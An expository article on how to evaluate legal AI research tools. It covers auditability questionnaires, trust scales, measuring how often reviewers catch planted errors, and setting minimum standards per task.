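One of the tools keeps the whole document on the screen and fades the less important words to grey. Of the 14 participants who compared it with an AI-written summary, ten preferred the faded text. They could still read the words it faded. With a summary, one of them complained, "I don't know what got left out". Of the four who preferred summaries, one found the grey words hard to ignore. Another called the faded text useless because lawyers have to read every word, but that objection applies even more to a summary, which leaves words out. Stated preferences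 aren't always consistent, so it helps to watch people work as well as ask them.

One participant wanted every answer to link to the exact source reference, and another would trust answers more if they controlled the database that the tool searched. Two tested tools by asking questions whose answers they knew or by comparing the output with earlier work. Only one or two people raised each point, so the interviews are useful for choosing survey questions but can't show how common a need is. The demonstrations also used computer science papers rather than legal documents.

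For *LEXPLORER*, Fürst, Fischer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 people who work with European Union law, most of them scholars. They then built Lexplorer, a prototype for exploring legal documents, and had 20 people try it, including five of the interviewees. Its users have to check sources in much the same way as users of an AI research assistant, although Lexplorer doesn't answer questions.

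The interviewees distrusted existing legal databases because documents were missing. They wanted to compare versions of a law and follow references to the exact provision. Provisions within the same article can have very different consequences. For example, Article 6(1)(a) of the GDPR lets companies process personal data with consent, while Article 6(1)(f) lets them do so for "legitimate interests". The evaluation also suggested that users need a record of how they reached a conclusion, so that they can return to it or explain it to a colleague.

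Even these experts often couldn't be sure they had found every relevant document, so users who are asked whether an AI answer is complete are likely to guess.

The interview guide is a useful model for evaluators. The researchers asked each person to walk through a recent piece of work, explain how they knew they had the current version of a document, and say whether they had ever used the wrong one by accident. Evaluators can learn more from questions like these than from "Is it important to check sources?", because few lawyers would answer no to that.

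### Turning those needs into a questionnaire

There doesn't seem to be an established questionnaire for perceived auditability, so an evaluator has to write one. The sample items below are statements about what a lawyer has just tried to do with a particular answer. She rates each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Ability | Sample item | Task that would test it |
|---|---|---|
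| Find the source | I could open the exact source for each claim | Open the source for a claim that the evaluator picks |
| Match passages to claims | I could see which passage supported which claim | Mark the words that support the claim |
| Explain the answer | I could explain to a supervisor why the answer follows from its sources | Explain it to a lawyer who hasn't seen it |
| Redo the search | A colleague could repeat the search from the information on the screen | Have a colleague repeat it and compare the results |
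| Recognise gaps | I could tell which sources the tool had not searched | Name a relevant source that the tool hadn't searched |

Each questionnaire item should ask about one thing. If a lawyer disagrees with "I could find and understand the source", the evaluator won't know whether she had trouble finding it or understanding it. The questionnaire also needs an "I didn't try" option. A lawyer who never opened a link can only guess whether the passages were easy to find, and her guess shouldn't count the same as an answer from a colleague who looked for them.

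It also helps to ask lawyers about specific tasks, because a single rating for the whole product would hide differences in how much they trust it for each one. Williams uses the term "functional specificity" for trust that reflects what each part of a system can do. A lawyer might reasonably trust a tool to find a statute but not to check whether a case is still good law.

### Testing whether the items belong together

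An evaluator who wants to average the items into one score should first check that people answer them consistently. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which in its simplest form is:

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. Five items with an average correlation of 0.45 have an alpha of 2.25 / 2.8, or 0.80, which most researchers would accept. But twelve items with an average correlation of 0.25 also reach 0.80. A long questionnaire can therefore have an acceptable alpha even if its items are only weakly correlated.

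Factor analysis is a better test of whether the items measure one thing. It finds groups of items that people tend to answer alike. If items about finding sources form one group and items about explaining the answer form another, the evaluator should report a separate score for each. Factor analysis usually requires a few hundred respondents, so a firm with 15 lawyers should report results for each item separately.

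The score could also just reflect how much people like the tool. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface for checking AI answers about scientific papers. People who found the interface more pleasant to use tended to say they trusted the AI more, with a correlation of 0.73 between usability and trust ratings.

To separate auditability from general satisfaction, the evaluator can add items such as "I enjoyed using this tool" and check whether the answers to them group separately from the answers about auditability. A more convincing test is an experiment in which lawyers rate two versions of the same answer, one with links to the exact passages and one with links to the first page of each document. If the survey separates the two, the auditability score should fall more than the satisfaction score on the second version. The evaluator can also compare the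 ratings with results on the tasks in the table. Lawyers who say they can match passages to claims should succeed at it more often than those who say they can't.

### An established scale for trust

Evaluators can use an existing questionnaire to measure trust. Researchers who study AI most often use the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has seven items about trust, such as "The system is dependable", and five about distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension, so many later researchers have reversed the distrust scores and averaged all twelve items.

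In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested the scale with 1,485 people, who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rated them. A model with a single dimension fitted the answers poorly, but one with separate dimensions for trust and distrust fitted acceptably, so the researchers recommend measuring the two separately.

Combining the trust and distrust scores can hide differences between users. Suppose one lawyer averages 6 out of 7 on the trust items and 5 on the distrust items, perhaps because the tool finds good cases but sometimes misdescribes them. Another averages 4 on trust and 2.2 on distrust. After reversing the distrust scores, both lawyers have a combined score of 4.75. The first is both impressed and wary, while the second has no strong feelings, so a firm would want to train them differently.

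Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of the published studies that use the scale change its wording, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Such changes can affect what the scale measures, but few researchers retest the scale after making them. Researchers usually use single questions and homemade scales in only one study, so nobody can compare the results with those for another tool.

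Scharowski and colleagues adopt a definition of trust that requires uncertainty and vulnerability. A volunteer trying out a legal research tool on an invented problem has little to lose, so her rating may not predict how much she will trust the tool when she has to sign a court filing.

### Ratings of a legal research assistant

In *LawCompass*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people with and without legal backgrounds to complete three tasks with a Chinese legal research assistant of the same name and rate it on a five-point scale. The assistant attaches a link to each citation so that users can see the original text and whether the provision is still valid. Participants with legal backgrounds rated the trustworthiness of its evidence 3.8 on average, and the others rated it 4.5.

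The participants without legal backgrounds gave higher ratings on all six questions, but this gap was the largest, at 0.7 points compared with 0.3 to 0.5 for the others. Legal training may therefore have made participants more sceptical of the evidence in particular, rather than harsher in general.

We can't tell how likely that is, because the paper doesn't give the number of participants. If there were ten people in each group and the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95% margin of error on the gap would be about 0.75 points, so chance could explain all of it. With 30 in each group, the margin would be about 0.4 points, and the gap would probably be real. The paper also says the averages came from "rating the collected open-ended feedback". If that means the researchers turned comments into numbers, the scores partly reflect their reading of the comments.

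The study tested no other tool, so it can't show whether LawCompass earns more trust than its competitors. It also can't show which group's rating was more accurate. In a separate test on 20 legal questions, two people with legal backgrounds judged the top five passages the system retrieved, and its precision was 79%. Since about one passage in five was not relevant, 3.8 may be a more sensible rating than 4.5. The overall average of 4.2 describes neither group, which gives evaluators a reason to report lawyers' ratings separately.

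### Less trust but no more editing

Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured trust and behaviour in the same people. Their participants worked on scholarly questions, so the results may not carry over to lawyers. But like lawyers checking an AI answer, they had to compare an AI-written text with long documents.

PaperTrail splits both the AI's answer and the source papers into claims. Clicking on a claim in the answer highlights the matching claim from a paper and its evidence. Teal cards show the paper claims that the answer includes, and red cards show relevant ones that it omits. A bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covers. In the comparison interface, users clicked on a highlighted sentence to see the source text word for word, as with citations in commercial chatbots.

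The participants were 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each used both interfaces, in random order, and they were advised to spend about 20 minutes on each task. They first edited a 300-word AI draft that compared four papers on Mars exploration, and then an AI-written defence of one paper against likely criticism. They could ask the AI questions about the papers as they worked.

| Average | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail | Could chance easily explain the difference? |
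|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (out of 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | No |
| Share of the draft left unchanged | 0.73 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Confidence in the edited text (out of 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | Yes |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 | No |
| Mental workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | Yes |
| Clicks on source features | 8.3 | 12.5 | Yes |

The researchers used the second row as their measure of reliance. They counted how many words a participant had added, deleted or replaced, ignoring common words such as "the", and compared this with the length of the longer version:

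reliance = 1 − (words edited / words in the longer version)

For example, a participant who replaced 40 of 150 words would score 1 − 40/150, or 0.73. On average, people kept about three-quarters of the draft with either interface, although they trusted the AI less after using PaperTrail.

More than half the participants mentioned a lack of time. PaperTrail took about 90 seconds on average to process a question that wasn't on its prepared list, and one person called it "excruciatingly slow". Another said, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". A third read none of the papers and considered the AI's text close enough for the task. A fourth used the time to question the AI about its accuracy and made no edits. Others struggled with the crowded layout, which showed only a line or two of some texts at a time on a small laptop.

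These accounts make it plausible that people noticed problems but didn't have time to fix them. The editing score can't confirm this, because a researcher who corrects the one false number in a draft gets almost the same score as one who changes nothing. Some participants may also have left text alone because PaperTrail had shown them evidence for it. Nobody graded the finished texts, so the study doesn't show which interface led to fewer errors.

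The study also analyzed only 26 people, so it could easily have missed a modest increase in editing. It had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about half a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. The researchers had excluded 12 of the 38 people who took part, some because they rushed through without using the interface and others because they gave up on its features when the system was too slow. Leaving them out probably makes users look more diligent than they would be in practice.

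Lower trust isn't necessarily an improvement either. The red cards make almost any short answer look incomplete, because it can't include every relevant claim from four papers. The researchers would have had to check the accuracy of the AI's answers to find out whether the extra caution was justified.

People who trusted the AI more also kept more of its draft when they saw ordinary citations (a correlation of 0.57), but there was almost no such relationship with PaperTrail (0.06). The group was small, so this difference is only suggestive, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that a trust score predicts behaviour equally well for every interface.

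### Approval without a test of auditing

*OntoKG-EQ* (Nasir, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produces findings about companies' shares and shows the data behind them in an audit display. To measure what people thought of the display, the researchers had 17 people, six of them finance professionals, rate eight findings. They also designed a separate test of whether people could audit with the display, but they haven't run it.

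| | Finished study | Planned test |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 17 | None yet |
| Display | Each finding alone, then with its evidence | The same facts arranged in two ways |
| Cases | 8 findings from the system | 4 supported, 4 contradicted and 4 with too little evidence |
| Measures | Trust, perceived completeness and preference | Correct decisions, correct sources and time |

When participants saw the evidence, average trust rose from 2.93 to 5.79 out of 7, and perceived completeness rose from 2.10 to 5.44. These increases are large, but everyone saw the bare finding before the fuller version, so participants could easily have guessed which one the researchers hoped they would prefer. Impressive but irrelevant figures might also have raised the ratings. As in the BLIP study, nobody tested whether participants could spot a wrong answer.

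Ratings of completeness are particularly doubtful, because users can judge only the evidence they see. When Nasir and colleagues checked the system's 21 original findings, they saw that the evidence for two of them left out the unusual trading volume that had triggered the finding. A user would have had to know how the system worked to notice the omission. The researchers now describe the ratings only as evidence of preference.

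The planned test would show whether people can tell supported findings from contradicted ones and recognise when the evidence is insufficient. It wouldn't show whether seeing evidence is better than seeing none, because both displays contain the same facts. Testing that would require a third group that works from the findings alone.

### What performance tests miss

Asking users is still worthwhile, partly because a performance test can go wrong in ways that only they can explain. Fürst and colleagues first planned to score people objectively on finding a fixed number of legal documents that met set criteria. The legal scholar who tried this design hardly used Lexplorer and kept asking what the task had to do with their work. The researchers switched to open-ended tasks, such as exploring how courts had developed the definition of "personal data", and the next tester said these resembled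 their own work. Two people can't settle which design is better, but scores alone wouldn't have shown the researchers why the first one failed.

Users can also report how hard a tool is to use. In the main Lexplorer evaluation, 14 of the 19 people who answered agreed that the interface was intuitive and responsive, but many disagreed that the tasks took little mental effort, and several felt overwhelmed by the number of features. The researchers would have missed these difficulties if they had recorded only whether people finished the tasks or asked only whether the interface was intuitive.

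Burden matters because lawyers can choose not to use a tool, or not to check its answers. Participants interviewed by Swoopes and colleagues said they considered ease of use, cost, confidentiality and whether their peers liked a tool. People in a busy office may ignore a feature that takes too many clicks, even if it works well in a performance test, where they are asked to check answers.

Ratings are most useful when the evaluator collects them right after a task with a known result. If a lawyer says she could see which passage supported each claim but marks the wrong passages, the interface is giving her false confidence. If she marks the right ones but says it was difficult, the interface works but may need simplifying before she would use it every day. The evaluator has to measure her catch rate to learn whether she also notices wrong answers.

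## Testing whether reviewers catch wrong answers

To measure a reviewer's catch rate, an evaluator has to give the reviewer some answers that the evaluator already knows are wrong. Ordinary work doesn't reveal the rate, because nobody counts the errors reviewers miss. As Williams points out, if reviewers accept most of a tool's output unchanged, the tool may be reliable or the reviewers may be lenient. A strict verification policy doesn't show that reviewers catch errors either. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case that Williams describes, a law firm required its lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of them still filed hallucinated material.

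### Appropriate reliance as two rates

An evaluator can measure appropriate reliance with two rates:

acceptance rate = right answers accepted / all right answers

catch rate = wrong answers caught / all wrong answers

A reviewer who can't tell right answers from wrong ones can still get a perfect score on one of the two measures. Someone who accepts every answer accepts 100% of the right ones but rejects 0% of the wrong ones, and someone who rejects every answer gets the reverse.

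The idea comes from research on automation in aircraft, ships and factories. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes two mistakes people make with machines. Misuse is relying on a machine that isn't up to the job. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting a machine that works, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers.

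Lee and See argue that people avoid relying on a machine too much or too little if their trust matches what it can do, which they call calibration. They add that trust should also rise and fall with differences in capability, which they call resolution. If a research tool is much better on settled law than on unsettled law, a lawyer who trusts it equally on both has poor resolution, even if her trust is about right on average.

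*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. It uses Schemmer and colleagues' definition of appropriate reliance, which is the ability to "discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice" and act accordingly. But only 13 of the experiments reported how often people accepted wrong advice, and only 8 reported how often they rejected right advice, while 16 reported how often people's final decisions were correct.

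### How a good overall score can hide a low catch rate

Suppose a reviewer checks 40 answers, of which 30 are right and 10 are wrong. (These figures are invented.)

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Wrong answers | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Her acceptance rate is 90% and her catch rate is 40%. She judged 31 of the 40 answers correctly, or 77.5%. Someone who accepted every answer unread would have scored 75%.

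Her review did some good. She caught four errors, whereas rejecting seven answers at random would have caught fewer than two on average. Her review also reduced the share of wrong answers from 25% to 18% (6 of the 33 she accepted). But a firm that knew only the 77.5% figure might not realise that she had accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

The overall score also depends on how many answers are wrong. If only 50 answers in 1,000 were wrong and her two rates stayed the same, she would accept 855 right answers and catch 20 wrong ones. She would be correct 87.5% of the time, compared with 95% for accepting everything, so her review would look harmful even though it caught 20 wrong answers. Rejecting a right answer usually wastes some research time, while accepting a wrong one can make a client lose the case, so counting the two mistakes equally makes little sense.

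Changing a tool's design can improve people's decisions overall without helping them catch errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

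Other changes improve one rate but worsen the other. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) gives the example of cognitive forcing functions, features that push people to think before they accept advice. With them, people accept less wrong advice but also reject more correct advice.

### Finding out whether the tool misled the reviewer

A low catch rate could mean that the tool led the reviewer astray, or that she would have made the same mistakes without it. To find out which, an evaluator can ask for her own answer before showing her the tool's. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did this. Researchers can then calculate two further measures, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas. In plain words, they are:

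relative AI reliance = times she switched to the tool's right answer / times she started out wrong and the tool was right

relative self-reliance = times she kept her own right answer / times she started out right and the tool was wrong

Suppose the reviewer in the example had written down her own answers first.

| The tool's answer | Her first answer | Questions | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
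| Right | Right | 18 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | 5 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 9/12, or 75%, and her relative self-reliance is 4/5, or 80%. She accepted six wrong answers, but gave up a right answer only once. On the other five questions, she had already got the law wrong. A warning to be more sceptical of AI might not help her much with those, because she knew nothing that contradicted the tool.

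This design is time-consuming for legal research, because the lawyer has to research every question before she sees the AI answer. By then she also knows far more about the question than a lawyer who starts with the tool. It takes less time to have a second group answer the same questions without AI. This shows how often people get a question right without seeing a wrong answer first, but not whether a particular reviewer changed her mind.

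### Planting the errors

The evaluator starts with answers that lawyers have checked and inserts errors into some of them. Without that check, a reviewer might lose a point for finding a real mistake in an answer that was assumed to be right. The best errors to insert are modeled on ones the tool has actually made, and an evaluator who has already graded the tool's answers will have examples.

Liu and colleagues tested AI checkers with five kinds of citation error found in real court filings. The same kinds of error can be used to test people. The last two rows of the table add errors that matter in research answers.

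| Error | How to plant it | How a reviewer can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Change the volume, series or page so that the citation leads nowhere | Look up the citation |
| Wrong case name | Swap in the name of another real case | Compare the name with the citation |
| Wrong page | Change the page number | Open the page |
| Altered quotation | Replace a word or two with synonyms | Search the opinion for the exact words |
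| Misstated holding | Change what the court decided | Read the relevant part of the case |
| Outdated law | Use a rule that a court or legislature has since changed | Check a citator or the statute's history |
| Missing authority | Remove an exception or a controlling case | Research the question again |

When Liu and colleagues planted an invented case or a wrong name in a brief, they changed every mention to match, so that a checker couldn't spot the error by comparing mentions. They planted only one error per citation. When testing people, planting only one error per answer is better still, because the evaluator can then tell which error a reviewer has caught.

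Some errors also do more harm than others. In one of Liu and colleagues' altered quotations, a dispute that "falls within those carve-outs" became one that "resides within those exclusions". A lawyer who missed the change would misquote the court but still understand the law.

A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described a more dangerous kind of error in the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools. Asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence, a tool might answer that the courts are split and wrongly cite a case as accepting the defence under certain conditions. An evaluator should report a separate catch rate for each kind of error, because a reviewer could catch every invented case and still miss every error of this kind.

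It also helps to prepare a right and a wrong version of each answer, similar in length and tone, and show each version to half the reviewers. If the wrong answers were all about tax and the right ones about contracts, reviewers might miss the errors only because they didn't know tax law.

Liu and colleagues planted errors in half of their excerpts, which is too many for a test of human reviewers. Reviewers who notice that every second answer is wrong will probably search harder than they do at work. But with fewer wrong answers, the catch rate is less certain. If one reviewer catches 4 errors out of 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%. Twenty such reviewers would make 200 decisions about wrong answers. If those decisions were independent, the margin of error would be about 7 points either way. The real margin would be wider, because some reviewers are more careful than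 others and some errors are easier to see. A test of this size is therefore better for judging a firm's review process than for ranking its lawyers.

The evaluator should use an invented client and keep the planted errors out of live files, because an error that everyone missed could end up in court.

### Recording what reviewers do

Reviewers should know that some answers may be wrong, as they would with any AI tool, but not how many or in what way. For each answer, the evaluator records whether the reviewer would rely on it, correct it or reject it, and what she thinks is wrong with it. A reviewer who rejects an answer only because it is too long hasn't caught the misstated holding in it.

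The evaluator also asks the reviewer how confident she is in each decision. In real life, she might have asked a colleague about a wrong answer she accepted with 60% confidence, but probably not about one she accepted with 95% confidence. The evaluator times her on each answer, as in a timing study, to see whether she catches more errors when she works more slowly.

A log of the sources a reviewer opened helps explain why she missed an error. If she never opened a misquoted case, she may need more time or a firmer rule about checking. If she opened it and still accepted the answer, the passage may have been hard to find or understand. The log can't show whether she read the page, though a source that was open for only four seconds suggests she didn't.

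What people read when checking an answer may matter as much as how long they spend on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report relying on the AI less, while those who used its explanations tended to report relying on it more. These relationships were fairly weak, and they don't show that reading evidence makes people sceptical, since sceptical people may be more inclined to read it.

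Afterwards, the evaluator shows the reviewers every planted error so they don't remember a false rule as real law. The evaluator also asks how they made their decisions, which can reveal whether they guessed how many answers were wrong. The debriefing will probably make them more alert, so a later test of the same people may overestimate how many errors they catch in normal work.

### A trial with court files

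Williams found that studies of legal AI measure how often tools fail but not how likely people are to notice. The closest evidence comes from a 2026 trial by Worledge and colleagues, in which law students reviewed requests for default judgment, which a court can grant when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. The cases were debt collection suits in Los Angeles, where court staff have about four minutes to check whether each file meets more than a dozen legal requirements.

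The researchers built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each requirement. It first picks out quotes and tables from the filings, and a program confirms that they appear there. The model then writes a short explanation based on them, and the reviewer can click through to the highlighted passage in the file.

The 66 students had 80 minutes of training, partly designed by a court attorney. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant, in separate rooms. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to 10 minutes for each, and decided whether the case met seven requirements. Three research assistants had independently labelled each case, and the researchers used the majority label as the right answer.

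The comparison covers 204 case reviews in each group, or 1,428 decisions on requirements. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published rates, so they are approximate.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 88% | 94% |
| Time per requirement | 49 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Defects missed, out of 89 | 22 | 14 |
| Satisfied requirements wrongly rejected, out of 1,339 | 144 | 76 |

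The assistant made students faster and more accurate, and neither result is likely to be due to chance. Accuracy rose mostly because students less often rejected requirements that the case had met. Their confidence rose by about 2 points out of 100, which could easily be due to chance.

These figures don't show how often students caught the assistant's mistakes, because a defect in a case is not the same as a mistake by the assistant. Worledge and colleagues looked separately at the wrong recommendations and found that students caught most of them. But students without the assistant generally did slightly better on the same items, so the wrong recommendations misled some students. Overall, the assistant's right recommendations helped students more often than its wrong ones misled them.

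The assistant's recommendations were right about 93% of the time, so students who accepted them all would have scored almost as well as those who reviewed them, and the difference could be due to chance. Based on the accuracy figures, the assistant made roughly 100 wrong recommendations, and the students who used it made roughly 90 wrong decisions. If they caught more than half of the assistant's mistakes, about 40 or more of their own errors must have come from overruling it when it was right. As in the invented example, the overall score barely reflects the errors that people caught.

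When a student ran out of time, the website marked the unfinished requirements as satisfied, which may have slightly distorted the record. If the assistant had also recommended "satisfied", the student would appear to have agreed with advice they had never considered. Students probably didn't run out of time often, since the average review took well under 10 minutes.

The students also differed from court staff in that they were new to the work but had a checklist and more than twice as long per case. Even without AI, they caught more defects than the court had. In one sample, the court had granted every request, including in six cases with defects that should have prevented a judgment. The researchers are planning a year-long study at the court, which could show whether people become less careful as they get used to the assistant.

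### From court files to legal research

Checking a court file is easier than checking legal research. Each file in the trial had about 55 pages, and the checklist stated what the law required. A student who doubted the date of a debtor's last payment could open the quoted passage, and one who suspected the assistant had missed something could read the whole file. A lawyer checking a research answer also has to check whether a case is still good law and binding in her court, and the source that matters may be anywhere in a huge database.

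The decisions were also yes or no, so a student who rejected a wrong recommendation automatically had the right answer. A lawyer who rejects a wrong research answer still has to find the right one, which gives her a reason to hope the AI's answer is good enough.

The trial suggests that how much the assistant helps depends on the task. It cut errors by about half or more on three requirements that involved searching for a specific fact, such as the debtor's address. Tracing who had owned the debt took more reasoning, and both groups caught only three of the six defects in that task. Six defects are too few to prove much, but many research questions are more like tracing ownership than searching for an address.

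The trial also does not show that the quotes helped, because no group saw recommendations without them. Other research gives reason to think they did. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that explanations of an AI system's advice have often failed to help people rely on it appropriately, and in many studies have made their reliance less appropriate. Worledge and colleagues cite experiments in which evidence that people could check worked better than an explanation of the system's reasoning.

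Experience with judges also suggests that legal professionals don't always defer to software. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews studies of judges who use risk assessments (computer predictions about a defendant's future behaviour) and finds no evidence of over-reliance. In one study, the influence of the recommendations declined over time. But a judge who often ignores a tool may be rejecting good advice along with bad. A judge can also compare a risk score with her own impression of the defendant, whereas a lawyer may have no impression of a case she hasn't read.

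### Whether meeting fake citations makes people check

Some lawyers may learn to check only after a fake citation has misled them. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, looked for this pattern in a survey of 380 law students in India. The 160 students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for the 80 who had never come across one.

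The researchers suggest that students may check citations because they have come across fake ones, but they accept that their data can't establish this. They surveyed students only once, so they can't tell which came first. Checking may well have come first, because a student who never looks up citations will rarely discover that one is fake.

Suppose every student receives 20 AI-generated citations, two of them invented. A student who checks all 20 finds both, but one who checks five at random has about a 55% chance of finding neither, in which case she would truthfully report that she had never found a fake. The survey would then show that students who had found fakes check more citations, even if finding one had changed nobody's habits.

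A third factor could also explain both. For example, final-year students may have used AI more and had more practice in legal research. The students rated themselves, and about 82% knew that submitting invented cases to an Indian court can lead to contempt proceedings, which gave them a reason to exaggerate how much they check. The researchers also used a convenience sample, so the averages may not hold for Indian law students in general.

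An experiment could show whether discovering a fake citation causes students to check AI answers more carefully. Researchers would randomly give half the students an exercise in which they discover that a citation is fake, and the other half a similar exercise with only real citations. A few weeks later, both groups would review a set of AI answers with planted errors. Researchers would use the log to see whether the first group opened more sources, and compare catch rates to see whether it found more of the errors.

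### Testing for missing authority

Nothing in an answer points to an authority it leaves out. Williams concludes that reviewing the answer can't reveal the omission "even in principle". That is slightly too strong, since a specialist may remember the missing case, though a lawyer working outside her own field usually won't.

Clinicians who check AI-drafted consultation notes face a similar problem. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human editing cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes made by speech recognition. But it says omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the clinician has to notice what isn't there.

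A study can measure both kinds of error by giving two groups of reviewers different resources. One group gets the answers and the sources they cite. The other also gets a research database and extra time to use it. Both groups review some answers that misstate holdings, some that omit relevant authority and some that have no errors. The results might look like this (the figures are invented).

| What reviewers could use | Misstated holdings caught | Missing authorities caught |
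|---|---|---|
| The answer and its cited sources | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| The same, plus a database and extra time | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

If the study had planted only misstated holdings, the extra research would have seemed almost useless. If it had combined the two kinds of error, it would have reported a 40% catch rate for the first group without showing that these reviewers missed nearly every omission.

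The appeal deadline discussed earlier would make a good test item if the planted version left out the 60-day rule. Reviewers should have to name the missing rule or case. Otherwise, someone who wrote "there may be other authority" on every answer would get a perfect score. The evaluator could also remove a case that only repeats a point another case makes, and a reviewer could sensibly accept that answer.

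The evaluator needs a reliable list of what each answer should contain, but one lawyer may not find everything. Two lawyers can research the question separately and compare their lists. If one finds eight important authorities, the other finds six, and four are on both lists, they have found ten between them. A standard estimate of the total, also used in wildlife counts, is 8 × 6 / 4, or 12, which suggests that two are still missing. The true number may be higher, because lawyers tend to find the same well-known cases and miss the same obscure ones.

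## Deciding whether a tool is fit for a research task

By this stage, an evaluator has estimated how often a tool is wrong, how many of its errors reviewers catch and how long checking takes. A firm has to combine these estimates to choose a tool, because only the errors that reviewers miss harm its clients.

### Errors that remain after review

The share of answers that are still wrong after a lawyer has checked them is:

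errors remaining = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose, using invented figures, that Tool A gives 15 wrong answers in 100 and reviewers catch 60% of them, so 6 reach clients. Tool B gives 8 wrong answers in 100, but reviewers relax because it is usually right and catch only 30%, so 5.6 reach clients. Tool B makes about half as many errors, but nearly as many reach clients. If reviewers caught less than 25% of Tool B's errors, more would reach clients than with Tool A.

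A gap of 0.4 points is also far too small to measure. If the evaluator estimated each error rate from 200 answers and each catch rate from 200 decisions, the final figures would have a margin of error of 2 to 3 points.

The severity of errors and the time needed to check answers distinguish tools better than a simple count of answers with errors. Thomson Reuters' *Best Practices for Benchmarking AI for Legal Research* (2025) contrasts a detailed, correct answer that has one wrong date with an answer that is wrong throughout and cites sources that seem to confirm it. In a simple count, both would count the same. Graders can call an error minor if a lawyer would correct it on opening the source, and serious if it could change the advice a client gets.

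Suppose Tool A mostly gets dates and page numbers wrong, while Tool B tends to miss exceptions.

| Per 1,000 answers | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 150 | 80 |
| Caught by reviewers | 90 | 24 |
| Errors remaining | 60 | 56 |
| Serious errors among those remaining | 12 | 30 |
| Checking time per answer | 25 minutes | 12 minutes |

Tool A now looks better because it leaves 18 fewer serious errors, but each of its answers takes 13 minutes longer to check. That adds about 217 hours, or 12 hours for each serious error avoided. A firm would gladly spend 12 hours to avoid missing an appeal deadline, but it might not for background research that a colleague will redo before anyone relies on it. The same firm could therefore sensibly use Tool A for court filings and Tool B for background research.

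Lawyers could also keep Tool B and change how they review its answers. If they caught 60% of its errors, only 32 would remain, though the extra review would probably take up much of the time the tool had saved them.

Thomson Reuters makes a similar argument with two imaginary systems. The first is 92% accurate at the start and 97% accurate after 18 minutes of checking. The second starts at 89% and reaches 99.9% after 10 minutes. The company is right that lawyers should care most about the final accuracy and the total time. But to reach those figures, users must correct about 99% of the second system's errors in 10 minutes, compared with about 63% of the first's in 18. That is optimistic, given that students working with an assistant in the trial with court files still missed 14 of 89 defects. Thomson Reuters also has an interest in drawing attention away from first answers, on which its Westlaw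 tool did worse than Lexis+ AI in 2024.

### Minimum standards for each measure

A weighted average lets a good result on one measure make up for a failure on another. Vals AI tested 13 models released between February and June 2026 on Legal Research Bench, where each item on a question's checklist is worth 1 to 3 points and at least one 3-point item covers the central legal conclusion. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the available points but satisfied the whole checklist, with valid sources, on only 42.9% of the questions. On points alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have come first. Newer models have since done better, but these results show how far the two scores can differ.

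Suppose a checklist has one 3-point item, for the central conclusion, and eight 2-point items. An answer that gets only the central conclusion wrong earns 16 of 19 points, or 84%, close to the best models' averages. Across the 13 models, 29.5% of answers missed at least one 3-point item. Another 4.3% satisfied every item but cited a web address that was invalid or didn't lead to the authority claimed.

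A firm can set a minimum for each measure, depending on what the lawyer will do with the answer. This is more practical than requiring an answer to meet every item on the checklist, which may be too strict because a lawyer can often use an answer that lacks one minor point. The standards and results below are invented.

| Measure | Minimum for background research | Minimum for court filings | The tool's result |
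|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without a serious error | 85% | 95% | 92% |
| Claims that their citations support | 85% | 95% | 96% |
| Serious errors caught on review | 50% | 80% | 55% |
| Time saved after checking | 20% | 0% | 30% |

The tool meets every standard for background research but fails two of the four for court filings. Its excellent citations can't compensate for that.

Someone has to choose the minimum standards a tool must meet, because testing can't determine them. The New York courts have set a very strict standard for their own judges and staff, telling them that general-purpose AI tools "are not suitable for legal writing and legal research".

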